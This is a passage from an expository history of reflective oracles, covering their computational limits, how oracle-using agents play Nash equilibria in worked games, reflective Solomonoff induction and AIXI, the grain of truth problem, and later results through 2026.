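The second example shows one limit on exact computation. The machine tosses no coins and its threshold is a simple fraction, yet the correct odds are irrational, so no program can print them as a fraction or a finite decimal. Similarly, Nash pointed out that games with three or more players may have only irrational equilibria, while two-player games always have rational ones, according to *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020).

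A program can still describe an irrational answer exactly, for instance as the positive solution of 2x² = 1. Taylor originally suggested brute force and polynomial solving, which would produce answers in this form. Each query has three possible cases: the machine's probability is above the threshold and the oracle answers 1, it is below and the oracle answers 0, or it equals the threshold, which gives an equation for the unknown odds. With n queries, this makes 3ⁿ combinations to test, and the existence theorem guarantees that at least one has a solution.

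There is probably no fast general method for finding the oracle's exact answers. Games also convert into queries, so such a method would also solve games exactly and quickly. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) reviews what is known about finding exact equilibria. For two players with rational payoffs, the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions exist by constructive fixed-point arguments. For three players, it is complete for FIXP, the corresponding class for computing exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations. Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for either class.

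The games in Theorem 5.1 are also large. Ten queries with up to three calls each give 70 players. With two actions per player, there are about 10²¹ combinations of actions. A full payoff table would be too large to write out, so an algorithm would have to work from the rules for the payoffs.

Approximate answers avoid irrational numbers. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. In the second example, the payoffs keep each copy's odds within 3ε of the main player's, and with ε = 0.001 the main player's odds must be within 0.01 of 1/√2. But ε-equilibria can also be hard to find. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding one is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks in inverse proportion to a power of the game's size. It also cites an earlier result for two-action games in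 which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. In these games, no player can gain more than 1/2 if everyone tosses a fair coin, but finding strategies that guarantee any fixed bound below 1/2 is PPAD-hard.

Fallenstein had already noted in the original comment thread that agents using a finite oracle would have to be playing a game much simpler than the computers they run on. Those computers would spend nearly all their time working out the oracle's answers, which Fallenstein thought was surely not the best use of them.

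A later forum post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, looks for a computable oracle that covers all sufficiently fast programs instead of a hand-picked closed set. Requiring each program to run in polynomial time is not enough, because a program could simulate a long computation for a while and, if it had not finished, query the oracle about itself with an exponentially larger time limit. A chain of such calls would reveal the result of any computation that eventually halts. The post therefore sets a bound at the start on the running time and query length of every program in the chain, so that only finitely many queries can arise. A commenter objected that the existence proof did not seem rigorous, but expected it to work.

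## From the draft to the published papers and later results, 2015 to 2026

Six weeks after the draft, on 22 March 2015, Taylor summarised the research in *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015) and listed two new papers. One was the game theory paper, now by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, in that order. The other, by Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor, applied the oracles to Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Taylor's list of earlier forum posts leaves out the February announcement, presumably because the game theory paper had replaced the draft. MIRI published both abstracts in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* on 28 April. An extended version of the game theory paper came out in August, and Fallenstein and colleagues published a five-page version in the proceedings of LORI, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction held in Taipei at the end of October.

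### An agent that makes one oracle call

Theorem 5.1 turns oracle queries into a game. In the other direction, the paper shows that agents using the oracle play a Nash equilibrium.

A machine W simulates the agent's whole environment, including the agent, and returns the outcome. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first picks a world at random according to the agent's beliefs. W(0) and W(1) are the same machine with the agent's output replaced by 0 and 1, respectively. A utility function u gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1.

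Running W(0) and W(1) many times to compare the averages could bring back the endless regress of mutual simulation. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine

E = flip((u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2),

where flip(q) returns 1 with probability q. The agent's whole decision rule is A = O(E, 1/2).

Each run of E samples one outcome for each action. E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so a correct answer from the oracle is also the best action. Ties cause no problem, as with the truth predicates. By Theorem 3.1, A chooses an action with the highest expected utility if and only if the oracle answers the query (E, 1/2) correctly.

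In the paper's example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

The agent makes its decision with a single oracle call about E and never runs E, so a simulation of a world with many such agents still finishes.

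Theorem 4.1 extends the result to several agents. Each agent i has a machine Eᵢ, which varies only agent i's action and runs the other agents' programs as usual. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers all these queries correctly.

### Three games

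The paper does not work through particular games with this rule, but the calculations are short. In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1, who wins if the choices match, gets s₂ on average from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails. E₁ therefore returns 1 with probability

(s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂.

Player 2 wins if the choices differ, and the same calculation gives 1 − s₁ for E₂. By Theorem 4.1, correct answers must form the game's only equilibrium, s₁ = s₂ = 1/2. Both machines then return 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to toss a fair coin for each. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle.

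In one coordination game, two players each receive 1 if both choose action 1, 1/2 if both choose action 0, and nothing if their actions differ. The game has three equilibria: both players always choose 1, both always choose 0, or each chooses 1 with probability 1/3. The average payoffs to each player are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, respectively.

Each of these equilibria results from some reflective oracle. We can construct such an oracle by setting its answer probabilities for the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) to the equilibrium probabilities. By Theorem 2.1(ii), the stronger form of the existence theorem, there are then correct probabilities for all the other queries. The fixed probabilities are also correct, by Theorem 4.1, because they form an equilibrium. The same argument works for every equilibrium of every finite game with rational payoffs. So the oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play, and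 it may be the worst equilibrium for them.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Let action 1 be cooperation. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other player does, so E returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 0, and both agents defect. They defect even if they are exact copies, because each agent varies its own action while holding the other's fixed.

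### Players who are not special

Fallenstein and colleagues present these results as a foundation for game theory that doesn't need the list of players they had objected to. They succeed in this, because an opponent is part of W.

Each agent must still be able to pick itself out of the world, because W(0) and W(1) replace the output of one particular part of it. The paper assumes that W(0) and W(1) are given. Theorem 4.1 also assumes that all the agents have the same oracle and the same model of the world, including one another's source code. The shared oracle replaces the assumption that players arrive at the same equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting a fixed point, known to all the players, of their beliefs about one another. They add that equilibria arise naturally only insofar as it is "natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle".

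In the March digest, Taylor described the relationship between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria as a "one-to-one correspondence". This is true only of equilibria and the oracle's odds on the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2), not of equilibria and whole oracles. Fallenstein had already pointed out, when answering questions about the truth predicates, that a reflective assignment contains information about many things besides one game. For example, the machine that repeats the oracle's answer about itself allows three different odds, and each can be combined with any equilibrium of an unrelated game, so at least three oracles produce each equilibrium.

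### Other kinds of equilibrium

On 9 May 2015, Taylor and five others met at Stanford to look for oracle versions of other equilibrium concepts. According to the *MIRIx Stanford report*, the easiest was trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which rules out equilibria that depend on players never making mistakes. The group added a little noise to every oracle call and took the limit as the noise shrank to zero.

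For example, suppose two players each get 1 if both choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing their action alone. But with noise, each player sometimes chooses 1 by accident, so choosing 1 is strictly better for the other. Only the equilibrium in which both choose 1 remains.

The group also tried to define an evidential equilibrium, in which players treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do. The group started from a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions and evaluated each action by the player's average utility when the player takes it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualified, because if the players nearly always both cooperate and otherwise both defect, a player who cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too.

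A commenter showed that the definition allowed far too much, because the small probabilities on unplayed outcomes could be chosen freely. In Matching Pennies, suppose both players nearly always choose heads and otherwise both choose tails. Player 2 loses either way, so the definition counts heads as a best choice for player 2 and accepts an equilibrium in which player 2 is certain to lose. The poster agreed that the definition was probably wrong and proposed another, but then said that it also seemed wrong.

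The third attempt allowed the oracle's answers to different queries to be correlated. The group hoped this would produce correlated equilibria, in which players act on related signals. But the agents still ignored any correlation between their own action and the others' actions. In Matching Pennies, both players could then follow the same coin toss, and Player 2 would lose every round while believing that heads and tails were equally good. Fallenstein had raised the same problem about cached oracle calls. The group ran out of time before finding a better way for agents to evaluate their actions.

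### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The second 2015 paper, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), applied the oracle to learning. In slides from July 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor added the bits so far as an input to each query, as in Fallenstein's single-bit method, and used the version of the oracle that covers non-halting machines.

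Given a machine M that might not halt, they build a machine N that halts with probability one. N queries the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, N returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it moves the threshold to 3/4 if the answer was 1, or to 1/4 if it was 0, and repeats with the new threshold. If M returns 1 with probability 0.7, the first four answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and N returns them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The probability that N has returned 1 is therefore 0.6875 after four rounds, and it approaches 0.7 as the process continues.

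To predict the next bit, the reflective inductor picks such a machine at random, with shorter programs more likely. It keeps the machine with probability equal to the machine's chance of producing the bits observed so far, and otherwise picks again. Once it keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. If two machines are equally likely to be picked and give the observed bits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the inductor uses the first nine times as often as the second.

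This predictor converges to the correct probabilities in any environment that a machine with the oracle can simulate. The environment may even consult the predictor and output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, in which case the correct probability of each bit is 1/2. The reflective version of AIXI can learn that its world contains other copies of itself, and then roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues cautioned that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real predictors will have to reason under uncertainty about mathematical facts.

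Cole Wyeth later pointed out in a comment under *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* that this method, which picks a machine at random, works only if the machine's prior weight can be calculated as precisely as needed. The usual weights for Solomonoff induction depend on the length of the shortest description of each hypothesis. A program can approximate such a weight from below but can't determine how close the approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use a machine that approximates the weighted sum of all hypotheses from below and queries the oracle about itself to find the probability the machine gave to the history so far. The oracle then assigns whatever probability is missing.

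### The grain of truth problem

The game theory paper covers agents that already know one another's source code. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who must learn about each other in an infinitely repeated game. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player plays a best response to its beliefs and those beliefs assign positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use.

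It is difficult to find a large set of strategies that meets this condition. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), which Leike had joined by then, explained that the best reply to an opponent who considers a given list of strategies is usually missing from the list, and that adding it creates a new best reply that is also missing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one small set meets the condition. Its members cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the best replies outside the set.

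Leike and colleagues solved the problem by taking the set of all strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes the best replies because such a machine can also compute them. The method applies the decision rule from the game theory paper to a different quantity, V, which is the best achievable total of future rewards after an action. To compare actions a and b, the agent asks the oracle whether a machine that returns 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2 does so with probability above 1/2. The agent needs the oracle even if it can calculate both values to any precision, because no finite precision shows that two values are exactly equal.

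Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all queries and works in stages. At stage k, it takes the first k queries, restricts the odds to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs each machine for k steps. It rejects any set of odds that it can already show to be wrong and backtracks when none are left.

The algorithm allows for rounding so that it doesn't reject correct odds. At stage 3, odds of 5/8 stand for anything from 9/16 to 11/16. Suppose the algorithm tries 5/8 for the liar machine, and the machine finishes in the steps allowed. The oracle answers 1 with probability at least 9/16, so the machine returns 0 at least that often. The correct answer is then 0, so the algorithm rejects 5/8. With odds of 1/2, the algorithm can only establish that the machine returns each value with probability at least 7/16, so it keeps those odds.

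The probabilities for each query converge, but the algorithm never shows how close they are to their limits. Although the search is explicit, the proof that it never runs out of options relies on the 2015 existence theorem and its fixed-point argument.

If the agents do not know what game they are playing, best replies to their beliefs may not lead to an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example with repeated Matching Pennies, in which player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and player 2 always plays heads. Either player could win every round by changing strategy. But each starts out almost certain that any change would bring zero reward forever, so neither ever tries one.

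Thompson sampling avoids this trap. An agent using it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to learn. For any ε, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. But this does not guarantee cooperation. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike noted that constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the outcome depends on the agents' priors and on chance.

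### Completing the proof in 2025

Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Wyeth and Hutter in August 2025. They wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully or correctly stated and proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling. For known games, it only suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could be met, without constructing the set of strategies that the argument needs. It also required the players to know that their opponents were Bayesian, which turned out to be unnecessary.

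The 2025 paper keeps the step version of the oracle and the rule for comparing two actions, and extends both to more than two symbols. It adds a single strategy that gives every strategy in the set some fixed share of its probability. Each player uses this strategy to predict every opponent. Theorem 21 covers infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. If all players give best replies to these predictions, then with probability one their play eventually gets and stays arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

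This is possible even in Matching Pennies, where the players have to randomise, because a player's choice between two equally good actions depends on the oracle's answer, which may be random. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, but that reply may not belong to the set of strategies that use the oracle.

### Evidential agents

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, kept the oracle but replaced causal decision theory. Their agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, and treat each possible action as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent facing an exact copy would compare a payoff of 2/3 for mutual cooperation with 1/3 for mutual defection, and would cooperate.

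The oracle lets these agents include one another among their hypotheses. Their prior favours worlds with short descriptions, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents expect some similarity from the start. Meulemans and colleagues replace Nash equilibria with "embedded equilibria", which take such similarities into account. They prove that the agents approach a subjective version, in which each agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong about the consequences of actions it never takes.

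### Prediction without games

Kusum keeps the step version of the oracle and drops the agents and games. The question is whether a reflective predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of what it sees. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits. The original form of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule because the adversary can use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits.

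With a reflective oracle, other hypotheses can use those forecasts too. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that copies the predictor on the odd bits and follows the rule on the even bits. A machine with the oracle can compute this hypothesis, so the predictor already gives it some weight, say 1/1024. The predictor therefore assigns the whole sequence at least 1/1024 of the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. The two give the same probabilities for the odd bits, so they differ only on the even bits. This means the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, and its probability for the correct bit approaches 1.

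The same argument works for rules that specify probabilities or ranges of probabilities. Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds for every sequence. If the predictor keeps making forecasts between, say, 60% and 70%, the proportion of 1s among the bits with those forecasts eventually comes close to that range, provided that forecasts near its edges are given less weight.
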